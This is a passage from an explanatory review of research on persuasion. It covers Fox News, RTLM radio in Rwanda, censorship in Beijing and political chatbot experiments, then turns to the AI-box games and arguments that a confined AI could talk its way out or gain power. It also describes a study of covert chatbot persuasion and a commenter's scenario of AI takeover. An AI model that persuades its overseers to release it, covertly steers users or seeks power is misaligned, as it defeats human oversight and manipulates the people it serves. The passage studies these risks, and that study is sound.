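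A longer experiment could measure influence that builds up over years, but influence over a whole population is harder to measure. An experiment that randomises individuals compares them with a control group, which cancels out anything that affects both groups. Suppose a news feed raises support for a policy by 2 percentage points among people who see it, and conversation adds another 3 points when a whole town sees it. A researcher who shows the feed to 100 of the town's 10,000 people will measure about 2 points, because hardly anyone those 100 people talk to has seen it, and whatever does spread through the town also reaches the control group. Measuring the full 5-point effect would require comparing whole towns.

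Researchers can rarely choose which towns receive a channel, so they look for cases where access was close to random.

### Fox News

The conservative channel Fox News launched in October 1996, and local cable companies added it at different times. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared 9,256 American towns, about a fifth of which had the channel on cable by November 2000. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican vote share rose 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in similar towns without it. Voting trends in the two groups had not been diverging before the channel launched.

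About 35% of households could get the channel, so the national effect was about 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points, or 200,000 votes. That was probably enough to decide the 2000 election.

The persuasion rate, here the share of non-Republican viewers whom the channel won over, depends heavily on who counts as a viewer. DellaVigna and Kaplan divided the shift in votes by the extra audience that cable brought, with a small adjustment for turnout and existing party support:

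| Who counts as a viewer | Towns compared within the same | Vote shift | Extra viewers | Persuasion rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone who recalls watching in the past week | Congressional district | 0.42 pp | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Anyone who recalls watching in the past week | County | 0.69 pp | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| People who watched for a full half hour | Congressional district | 0.42 pp | 3.7% | 11.6% |
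| People who watched for a full half hour | County | 0.69 pp | 2.5% | 28.3% |

These rates are similar to those from experiments on individuals. DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated that door-to-door canvassing and phone calls persuaded 4 to 26% of nonvoters to vote, and that a single political ad in a laboratory had a persuasion rate of 8% on voting intentions. Getting someone to vote is different from getting them to switch parties, but if exposing whole towns for years multiplied a channel's influence many times over, one might expect higher rates for Fox News.

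The influence seemed to last. The channel's effect was at least as large in 2004 as in 2000, though it should have faded if viewers had gradually learned to allow for the channel's slant.

The original estimate was probably too high. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40% of the places in the comparison group did have Fox News on cable in 2000. With better data, the range falls to 0.26 to 0.36 points. The estimate also depends on how towns are weighted. When DellaVigna and Kaplan weighted them equally, the estimate from comparing towns within congressional districts fell to 0.14 points, which they could not distinguish from zero.

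#### Channel numbers

By 2008 nearly all cable subscribers could get Fox News, so Martin and Yurukoglu used its position in the channel lineup rather than its availability. People watch a channel more when it has a low number, and cable companies often gave new channels whatever number was free. The position of Fox News did not predict how an area had voted in 1996 or how much local satellite subscribers, who saw a different lineup, watched the channel.

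Lowering Fox News's channel number by one standard deviation increased viewing by about 2.5 minutes a week. Among the people who watched more as a result, the extra viewing raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 points. The 2.5 minutes is an average, and presumably a few people watched far more while most watched no more. The estimate for MSNBC, a more liberal channel, was close to zero but imprecise.

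This is unusually direct evidence that position in a list can affect real votes. The search experiments measured only stated intentions.

#### Eight years of exposure

Martin and Yurukoglu also built a model of how influence accumulates. It places viewers and channels on a scale from left to right, and each year viewers move towards the channels they watch:

new position = (old position + 0.052 × T × channel's position) / (1 + 0.052 × T)

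T is the number of hours watched per week. (The full model adds up all the channels a person watches and includes random changes of mind.) Watching one hour a week for a year moves a viewer about 5% of the way to the channel's position. Eight years at that rate would move them about a third of the way.

According to the model, removing Fox News from cable would have lowered the Republican vote share by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The channel's audience roughly doubled over this period, and its coverage moved to the right. If these figures are right, an experiment lasting a few weeks could miss most of a channel's eventual influence.

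The later figures deserve less trust than the first, because the model assumes that people who stop watching keep, on average, whatever shift the channel produced. The repeated searches about Trump and Clinton and the longer feed experiment both suggested that effects level off. The 2008 figure also implies, implausibly, that Barack Obama would have won the popular vote by about 20 points, instead of about 7, without Fox News on cable.

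The model also estimates that if a single owner had controlled CNN, Fox News and MSNBC in 2008, the Republican vote share would have differed by 29 points between the slants that helped each party most. For CNN alone, the difference was 19 points. These estimates depend on the same assumption about fading. In the model, a channel's influence is limited because viewers prefer news they agree with, so a channel that moves too far loses the people it could have persuaded. By 2008 Fox News was already slightly past the point where moving further right would have gained Republicans votes.

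Comparing towns answers only part of the original objection. If Fox News changed what national politicians said or what other networks covered, it also affected towns that did not have the channel, and the comparison misses that shared effect because it captures only differences between towns. Neither paper measures it, so the true effect could be larger than the town comparisons suggest.

### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

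Hutu extremists set up the Rwandan station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) in 1993. In April 1994, attackers shot down the president's plane, extremists took over the government, and RTLM began to broadcast on its behalf. The station called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority. Over about the next three months, militias, soldiers and civilians killed at least 500,000 people.

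Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much of the violence the broadcasts caused. The method relies on Rwanda's hills, which block radio signals:

1. Software used a terrain map and the locations of RTLM's two transmitters to predict which parts of each village could receive the station.
2. The station's founders may have chosen transmitter sites where they expected support. The analysis therefore compares villages within the same commune (a local district) and adjusts for distance to the transmitter and for each village's own altitude and ruggedness.
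3. The remaining differences in reception depend mostly on whether a hill happened to stand between the village and the transmitter. This should have nothing to do with how willing the villagers were to kill.
4. The number of people whom local courts later prosecuted for violence in each village serves as a measure of participation.

A one-standard-deviation increase in RTLM reception raised participation in the Rwandan genocide by 12 to 13%. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 10% of all participation, or some 51,000 people, to the station. Reception of Radio Rwanda, whose broadcasts were much less extreme, had no detectable effect, so the content of RTLM's broadcasts seems to have mattered.

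The broadcasts drew more people into militia violence in neighbouring villages than in the villages that received them. About 6,000 people joined because their own village had reception, and another 16,000 because villages within 10 kilometres did. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the radio convinced some local leaders and young men, who then went from place to place recruiting others. An experiment that gave radios to random individuals would have missed most of this effect. The size of the spillover is uncertain, however, and the lower end of its 95% interval is about a quarter of the central estimate.

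#### The challenges

The political scientist Scott Straus surveyed more than 200 perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide, and most said radio was not the main reason they had joined in. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, he also compared when violence began in different regions with four possible broadcast ranges for the radio station RTLM. None of the four clearly supported the idea that broadcasts set off the killing. The international tribunal's judgment against the station's founders lists only about ten cases in which attacks followed a broadcast naming people or places. Straus concludes that RTLM had a "marginal but real" impact, partly by helping local elites to coordinate.

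This is closer to Yanagizawa-Drott's result than it may sound, because if the station caused 10% of participation, the other 90% would have happened without it. But the two researchers disagree about basic facts. Straus cites testimony that the mountain transmitter was weaker than the one in the capital, while in Yanagizawa-Drott's data it was ten times as powerful.

Straus also argues that the broadcasts mattered only because of the violence around them. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), a blog post about an early draft of Yanagizawa-Drott's paper, points out that comparing villages cannot disprove this. Every village compared was in a country where a genocide was under way, so the study can't show what the same broadcasts would do in a peaceful country.

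Another objection is that signal coverage doesn't measure listening. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, notes that the signal covered only 10% of the typical village. But Rwandans often listened in groups, in places with good reception, and farmed on slopes where the signal was better. One militia member listened to RTLM on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard.

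If the errors are random, they would usually make the estimated effect too small, so this objection does not explain why Yanagizawa-Drott found an effect. It is a bigger problem for the spillovers, because if people walked to the next village to listen, some of the apparent influence between neighbours was people hearing the broadcasts themselves.

Danning also tested whether reception helps predict which villages had more violence, and found that the model did almost as well without it. But a cause that accounts for a tenth of the violence can easily add little to a prediction. Facebook's election-day message, for example, probably produced tens of thousands of votes, but knowing who saw it would be almost useless for predicting who voted. FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, a summary Danning wrote for the free-speech organisation that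 employed him, is therefore wrong to take his result as a sign that reception is unlikely to have caused violence.

### The spread of the internet

Researchers have also compared places that got the internet or mobile phones earlier with places that got them later. According to Danning's review of this work, Chan and colleagues (2015) found that broadband availability increased racial hate crimes in the United States, but only in areas with higher levels of racism.

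This kind of regional comparison can detect effects that build over time or pass between neighbours. But it can't separate social media from everything else that broadband brought, such as news sites, forums and email. It also can't show whether the people who committed the crimes had seen anything hateful online. And since no one was steering what all these users saw, the result is weak evidence of what a system with a goal could achieve.

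The effect of a new channel can vary widely. Three studies in Danning's review linked better mobile phone coverage to more collective violence in Africa, while another linked it to fewer attacks on government and coalition troops in Iraq.

### Uncensored news in Beijing

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested whether giving university students in Beijing a way round the censor would undo most of the censor's influence. They gave some students, but not a control group, free access to the uncensored internet. The experiment ran from 2015 to 2017, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre.

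Free access alone did not lead students to look for politically sensitive news, so Chen and Yang also gave some students a temporary incentive. According to Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, the researchers paid $2.50 for each quiz that required a visit to the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. After this four-month incentive ended, these students still spent 3.4 more minutes a week on leading foreign news sites than students given only access. Of the students newly exposed to the uncensored internet, 23% later paid $4.50 a month of their own money to keep it.

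Those few minutes a week were accompanied by broad changes. The students knew more about current events, trusted the government less, were more pessimistic about China's economy and were more likely to plan to leave for graduate school abroad. Across all the outcomes, access with encouragement moved the median student from the 47th to the 56th percentile, according to Lantern. On a bell curve, that is a shift of about 0.23 standard deviations, nearly twice the effect of turning on X's algorithm. Many of these outcomes are attitudes or plans, and students at Beijing universities are not typical of the Chinese population.

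The news did not spread far beyond the students who read it. Lantern reports that when a student learned of a censored event from foreign news, their roommate became 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculate that this effect is too small for the information to spread widely, given how few students look for it. China's censorship could therefore survive even if many citizens gained access to the uncensored internet.

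Low demand limits control because nobody can persuade people with news they do not want to read. But it also makes control easier, because a censor does not have to block every route if most people never try the open ones. Yang told the American Economic Association that people have to be told where to look.

This weakens the earlier argument that a confined AI would have less power over people with an easy alternative. The Beijing students had an alternative and mostly ignored it until someone paid them to try it. If an AI's users believe they are already well informed, other sources may protect them very little. More encouragingly, a few months of small payments gave the students a lasting habit of using the alternative.

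### What accompanied the large effects

**A receptive audience.** In a study of Nazi Germany by Adena and colleagues (2015), included in Danning's review, antisemitic radio broadcasts increased denunciations of Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism but reduced them where it had historically been low. The broadband result has a similar pattern. Fox News is a partial exception. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, three extra minutes a week in 2008 made a typical Democrat 1.0 points more likely to vote Republican, compared with 0.4 points for a typical Republican, many of whom would have voted that way anyway. So a channel can persuade people on the other side, at least to change their vote.

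**The audience used few other sources.** Fox News had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels. Rwanda had few televisions and few newspaper readers outside the cities. RTLM's effect was about half as large in areas where primary education was one standard deviation higher, and Yanagizawa-Drott suggests this is because people there could read less extreme newspapers. In Beijing, other sources existed but had few readers.

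The Rwandan radio station RTLM told listeners that the government wanted them to kill Tutsis, would not punish them for it, and would treat anyone who refused as an accomplice of the enemy. The threat was credible because militias and the army killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. Listeners could therefore have acted out of fear or greed without coming to hate anyone. Some of the station's power came from the armed men who would carry out its threats. A confined AI would have that kind of power only if a government or an armed group acted on its words.

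## AI in conversation: persuasion by text it writes itself

A ranking channel can only show people what somebody has already written. If no page makes the argument that would persuade a particular reader, the ranker has nothing to promote, and an existing page can't respond to the reader's objections. A chatbot can write a case for any position within seconds, read the reader's reply and respond to it.

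Conversation seems to persuade people more than a written message does. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on political chatbots so far, with 76,977 British adults. Some people talked with GPT-4.5, while others read a 200-word message it had written. In the version published in *Science*, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points on a 100-point scale and the conversation by about 10.5. Smaller experiments by Argyle and colleagues had not clearly shown interactive messages to be more persuasive than a generic one.

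### AI against human persuaders

The most direct comparison with people is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 paid participants. In its experiments on attitudes, each conversation went like this:

1. The participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal. The score was the average of three answers, each from 0 to 100.
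2. Software paired them at random with an AI or a human who would argue for the proposal, without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.
3. The two typed to each other for up to ten turns, typically for about 14 minutes.
4. The participant rated the proposal again.

The effect is the difference in final ratings between people who met a persuader and the control group, adjusted for initial ratings. It is measured in points on the agreement scale, so an effect of 10 points does not mean that 10% of people changed sides.

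| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 tournament winners | Top performers among 1,154 entrants in a four-round persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better in major international competitions; chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
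| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each; saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The AI models shifted people's views by about 13 points on average. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with a human. The humans had an incentive to persuade, since the best in each group of experts could win £1,000.

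The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for two four-hour sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. Their deficit against the AI in the same study fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table uses the AI's average over three studies.)

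No individual persuader in the lay or debating groups clearly beat the AI. But each held only about 13 conversations, too few to measure one person's skill well, so a rare exception could have gone unnoticed. The experiment also paired strangers in a text chat, and a friend, or a salesperson in the same room, might do better.

### Speed, length and the number of claims

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. In another condition, the researchers limited the AI to about 55 words per message and made it wait about 92 seconds before replying. Its lead over the coached champion debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

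The chat software exaggerated the difference in speed between the AI and the human persuaders. It blocked copying and pasting, and the humans could not start typing while they waited for an answer. A campaign worker with a file of prepared replies would be faster than they were.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* attributes the AI's lead to how much information it gives. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Participants who talked to the restricted AI felt they had learned less and rated its arguments about 12 points weaker out of 100. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

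The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of about 4.6. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but persuaded no better. The restriction also changed length, speed and content at once, so we can't tell from it which mattered.

Hackenburg and colleagues found similar evidence in 2025 experiments in which they randomly gave models one of eight strategies. Telling the models to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be persuasive. Recasting the issue in terms of the person's moral values was less effective than the simple instruction, and so was deep canvassing, a technique built on listening and sharing experiences. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

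But they also tested a method that improved persuasion without adding many claims. A second model predicted which of at least 12 candidate replies would change the person's mind most, and the chatbot sent that one. For open-source models, this added 2.3 points to the effect but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 of the 2.3 points, so most of the gain must have come from something else about the chosen replies, perhaps which facts they used.

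### Experiments around real elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested the role of facts more directly by telling some chatbots not to use them. They randomly assigned voters in three countries to talk with an AI that supported one of two leading candidates. Participants rated their preference from 0 (entirely for one candidate) to 100 (entirely for the other). The table shows the average gap, after the conversations, between people who talked with one AI and people who talked with the other.

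| Election | Participants | Gap in preference (95% interval) | Gap when the AIs avoided facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States 2024, Harris and Trump | 2,306 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | Not tested |
| Canada 2025, Carney and Poilievre | 1,530 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 4.2 |
| Poland 2025, Trzaskowski and Nawrocki | 2,118 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | 2.2 |

When the chatbot avoided facts, the gap shrank by more than half in Canada and more than three-quarters in Poland. Because the researchers assigned the strategies at random, this is better evidence that information matters than a correlation with the number of claims. It does not show that more facts are always better, and a chatbot that must avoid evidence may also sound evasive.

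These gaps compare two AIs arguing for opposite sides. If both were equally effective, each moved people by about 1.4 points in the United States and 5 in the other two countries. A campaign whose opponent used an equally good chatbot on the same voters might gain nothing.

The small American effect fits the search experiments, where biased rankings had much less effect when the candidates were well known. Lin and colleagues also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views on the measure, those who talked to an AI arguing for it and those who talked to one arguing against it ended up 22.7 points apart.

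Americans were also 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris after talking with the pro-Harris AI than after talking with the pro-Trump one. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on votes at under one point. Half of the 3.1-point gap, the average effect of one AI, is still larger than that, but it measures intentions stated minutes after a conversation people had agreed to have, rather than votes. Participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), so the effect did not depend on hiding that aim.

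Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again over a month later and estimated that about a third of the change in candidate preference remained. They based this estimate on comparing each person's immediate change with their later change, so it may include changes the chatbot didn't cause. A direct comparison of the two groups at follow-up found no significant difference in candidate preference, though by then the study had little power to detect one.

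### Model size, personal data, accuracy and duration

Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using ten times as much computing power in training adds 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect, which was about 10.6 points for the leading models of early 2025. Among commercial models, size had no reliable effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. A small open-source model matched the weaker version once a second model chose its replies, so persuasive chatbots are not limited to companies with the largest models.

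The 2026 comparison with human persuaders used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The average effect was about 13 points, only slightly larger than the 2025 figures. The issues and questions differed between the studies, but there is no sign of a leap in persuasion like the one in mathematics or programming over the same period.

Giving a model personal data about the participant added 0.43 points to a baseline of 8.5, in line with the weak results for microtargeted messages.

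Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. Of all the models' claims, 81% were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods they tested would move people by 15.9 points. About 30% of the claims made in those conditions were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

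An AI that says only true things could therefore be about as persuasive, if it can choose which true things to say. Checking its facts would protect people from false beliefs but not from a one-sided case. People are also poor at spotting false claims themselves. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

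Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42% of it remained after a month. In the comparison with human persuaders, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the humans' fell from 7.3 to 0.4. Since 1.9 points remained, participants were not all just saying what the researchers wanted to hear. But anyone who wanted the change in opinion to last would probably have to keep talking to people.

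### Donations

The donation experiment mentioned near the start, from the same paper, tested whether the AI's advantage extends to actions. Its 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected money for the charity Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. After the conversation, participants chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3. The AI's lead was 14.7 pence, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. (Clark, in *Import AI 462*, reports 10.8 pence, the figure in an earlier version of the paper.)

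The AI persuaded more people to give something, but the larger difference was in how much donors gave. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable.

AppcoUK's earlier campaign raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. Participants in the experiment gave away part of a small bonus they had just received, and they did not have to find a card or fill in a form, so the result is weak evidence about requests that require a sacrifice. The canvassers had presumably also learned to raise money by speaking to people, not by typing.

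### The cost of getting someone to talk

In all of these experiments, the researchers paid people to read and reply. A campaign must first get their attention. Chen and colleagues, whose test with Meta advertisements showed how few people accept the invitation, also worked out what each persuaded voter would cost. They divided the cost of reaching one person by the lasting effect on that person:

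| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube ad that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an ordinary Meta ad | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the paid survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

A "persuaded voter" here is one extra person who supports in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants about a month later. Nobody measured votes.

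The chatbots look cheaper mainly because Chen and colleagues assumed that they would keep all of their effect outside a survey, while the ad would keep only 1%, the lowest of the expert estimates mentioned earlier. In the survey experiment, a video of a human speaker had about the same lasting effect as the chatbot. With the experts' median of 14%, an ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If chatbots also kept only 14% of their effect, they would cost about $340 to $530 per persuaded voter.

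The harsher assumption may be closer to the truth for ads. The television estimate above, six votes per $1,000, comes to about $170 per vote, although presidential votes are probably harder to change than opinions on tuition. Nobody has a comparable field estimate for chatbots that people must be induced to talk to, so we can't tell from these figures which method is cheaper.

A more persuasive chatbot would lower the cost. The one in this experiment was about as persuasive as the video, and in a second experiment ordinary campaign ads did at least as well as a newer model. But Chen and colleagues had told their chatbots to listen and build rapport, and in a typical conversation the chatbots wrote under 300 words in total, about as many as the AI that beat the debaters wrote in a single message.

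More persuasive text would not solve the shortage of people willing to talk to an AI. Prolific has around 110,000 active American users, enough to yield about 5,500 persuaded voters. Showing the $1 offer to 130 million adults on Meta would yield about 57,000 persuaded voters, if people respond to a campaign as readily as they did to a university.

### A chatbot people already use

The company behind a popular chatbot doesn't have to recruit anyone. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what such a company could do in secret. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other common features, and paid registered voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight:

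- One group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.
- Another group had the ordinary chatbot.
- The last group also had the ordinary chatbot, then one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with an interval from about zero to 0.07, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Judging by opinions straight afterwards, the covert approach would have shifted about 1% of votes in a ballot on the question, and the open conversation 21%.

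The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income, mentioning it in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject raised. That share would have been higher without help. After five weeks the chatbot had raised the subject with only a third of its users, so the researchers added suggested topics and an economics story to everyone's home page.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the result. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 SD among people the covert arguments reached, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose earlier chats had offered more openings received over twice as many arguments, but their views shifted no more than other users' did. Sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 per open one, which fits the idea that persuasion takes a lot of information.

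Chatbots on the platform could persuade people when they discussed the relevant subject. In an earlier week, the researchers had paid users to talk about social media and told some of the chatbots to present it favourably. This moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later.

Some users noticed the covert campaign. Compared with the ordinary chatbot's users, they rated their chatbot as slightly more biased and said they were less inclined to keep using it, though their use during the experiment was not detectably lower. Suspicion could also make the chatbot's arguments less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue for the consensus among economists and found it less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

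A determined company could push harder than Velez and colleagues did, or train the model to persuade instead of just changing its instructions. That would make the company easier to catch, since anyone can ask a chatbot the same questions over time and compare the answers. The participants also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more wary.

Few people raise politics with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that, in the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for. But someone who asks an AI for advice on a decision has already raised the subject and expects a long answer, so the effect of the open conversation is probably a better guide to the AI's influence on that person than the effect of the covert campaign.

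## The AI-box experiments and the argument over confinement

A confined AI could get out by persuading the person who controls it. In 2002 no AI could converse well enough to test this, so Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on AI risk, tested it with people. He kept meeting people who thought confinement was safe because the gatekeeper could always say no. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat while one of them played the gatekeeper, and to pay that person $10 if the AI stayed confined.

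### The games

Yudkowsky talked his way out in March 2002, and again in July against another gatekeeper, with $20 at stake. He then wrote rules for future games:

- The players talk for at least two hours. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but can refuse for any reason or none, and can drop out of character.
- The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases the AI. Tricking the gatekeeper doesn't count, and neither does getting a limited internet connection that a real AI could escape through.
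- The AI player can lie, but can't offer real money or make real threats.
- The AI player decides how any test inside the story turns out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can supply one and it works.
- The gatekeeper decides alone, without asking friends or a committee.
- Neither player reveals what they said unless both agree.

People then began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. According to his essay *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, he played three more games, won one and lost two, then stopped, partly because he disliked how losing changed him.

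A player known as Tuxedage ran the best-documented repetitions of the experiment, choosing the highest bidders as opponents. In the 2024 post *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a software engineer describes releasing the AI, played by a housemate called Ra, after about four hours.

| AI player | AI released | AI kept in | Stakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | 0 | AI player pays $10 or $20 for losing |
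| Yudkowsky, later games | 1 | 2 | Gatekeeper pays thousands of dollars for losing |
| Tuxedage | 3 | 3 | In two of the losses, gatekeeper pays $300 to play and $750 for losing |
| Ra, 2024 | 1 | 0 | None |

### What the games can show

The games show that a text chat can change the mind of someone who had firmly decided to refuse. Yudkowsky's first opponents said they couldn't imagine anything that even a superhuman AI could say to make them release it, but a human persuaded them within an evening. Being unable to think of a persuasive argument is therefore poor evidence that there isn't one.

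The experiments are weak evidence of how often a gatekeeper would let an AI out. Even if Yudkowsky's five games were a random sample, three wins in five would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample is also far from random, since people who pay hundreds of dollars to play are presumably curious about how they might lose. The gatekeeper who lost one of the expensive games later said they had tried to be indifferent to the money because they wanted to see the AI player's methods.

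No one keeps a full record of games. In *I attempted the AI box experiment again and won*, Tuxedage says that wins by the AI player were the exception among the many games people had played. A commenter on the 2024 post had won as gatekeeper without reporting it, and wondered whether others had done the same. If they had, the published record makes persuasion look more successful than it is, as publication bias did for nudges.

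Without transcripts, outsiders can't tell whether a gatekeeper gave in for a reason that exists only in a game. Yudkowsky kept them secret because he thought anyone who read one would say they wouldn't have fallen for that argument, though a different one might have worked on them. One commenter suggested that a trusted third party could read the logs and answer a few yes-or-no questions. A gatekeeper who had beaten Tuxedage once did something similar, reading the log of another game and confirming that the players had followed the rules.

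The games also differ from a real confinement in ways that make release both harder and easier. The person playing the AI is less capable than a superintelligence, has only a few hours, and needs the gatekeeper to release the AI explicitly. But the gatekeeper knows that nothing dangerous will get out, and has to accept whatever the AI player says about the imagined world. In one of the games Tuxedage lost, the players had changed that last rule to give the gatekeeper control of the story.

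A win by a human is therefore some evidence that a superintelligence could also win, but a loss is hardly any evidence against that. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right.

Before the $300 games, both gatekeepers put their chance of losing at 2% or less. They won, but afterwards they thought Tuxedage would beat an average person 80% or 90% of the time. Tuxedage wondered whether they said this to justify the money they had spent. Other people remain confident that they could not be persuaded. A commenter on the 2024 post offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that no human could talk them into releasing the AI, and predicted that nobody would accept.

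### The argument that confinement fails

Yudkowsky's argument is independent of the games. An AI is useful only if someone reads its output, so even a perfect box must include a human reader, and "humans are not secure." A superintelligence would understand that person better than they understand themselves, and could consider far more things to say than the person could prepare for.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, make a similar point about oracles but don't estimate how persuasive one would be. They assume, as a worst case, that at least one possible answer would lead to the oracle's release, and look for designs that are safe anyway.

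Sceptics doubt that intelligence can make up for a narrow channel. They argue that a superb chess program that starts without half its pieces could lose to a mediocre player, and that a confined AI is missing most of its pieces, because much human persuasion relies on giving people money, status or company.

The disagreement is clearer when "superpersuasion" is split into levels:

| Level | What the AI could do | Evidence |
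| --- | --- | --- |
| Below human | Persuade people of some things, but less well than a decent salesman | Current models exceed this in text chats |
| Ordinary human | Match a good salesman or a friend who really wants something | Models have beaten trained canvassers in text chats, though not in person |
| Charismatic leader | Get people to devote their lives to a cause | A few humans have done it, usually in unusual circumstances |
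| Many charismatic leaders | Do this with a great many people at once, adapting to each | Tailoring messages has added little in experiments so far |
| Hypnotic | Make people act against character by means nobody understands | Human hypnosis seems to need a willing subject |
| Complete control | Trigger any action with the right words or sounds | None in humans |

Someone can accept the first four rows and still doubt the last two. The chess comparison is a good argument against the last row, where the AI would need a detailed model of a brain it can observe only through text. It is a weaker argument against the middle rows, because each person a confined AI persuades can do things the AI can't, which is like gaining pieces during the game.

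*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on the same dispute, argues that an AI needs to be only slightly better at persuasion than the best humans, because humans such as Lenin and Napoleon have already taken over countries with the help of other people. Luck played a part in their success, but an AI could support many ambitious people at once and put more effort into those who made progress.

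The historical examples show that this is possible, but they give little evidence of how reliably anyone could repeat it, since most people with such ambitions fail. Backing many people at once would improve an AI's odds, but it requires contact with many people. The argument is therefore much stronger for a popular chatbot than for a confined AI that talks to a single gatekeeper.

Commenters on the essay raise other doubts. One argues that evolution has presumably shaped people to persuade each other much more than to do mathematics, so AI might take longer to surpass them at persuasion. Another asks what an AI would do with political power while it still needed people to keep civilisation running. A third answers that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up robot production, and then take over.

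### Four routes from information to power

An AI that can only provide information could gain power in at least four ways. Evidence about one is often of little use in judging the others.

#### Persuading one gatekeeper

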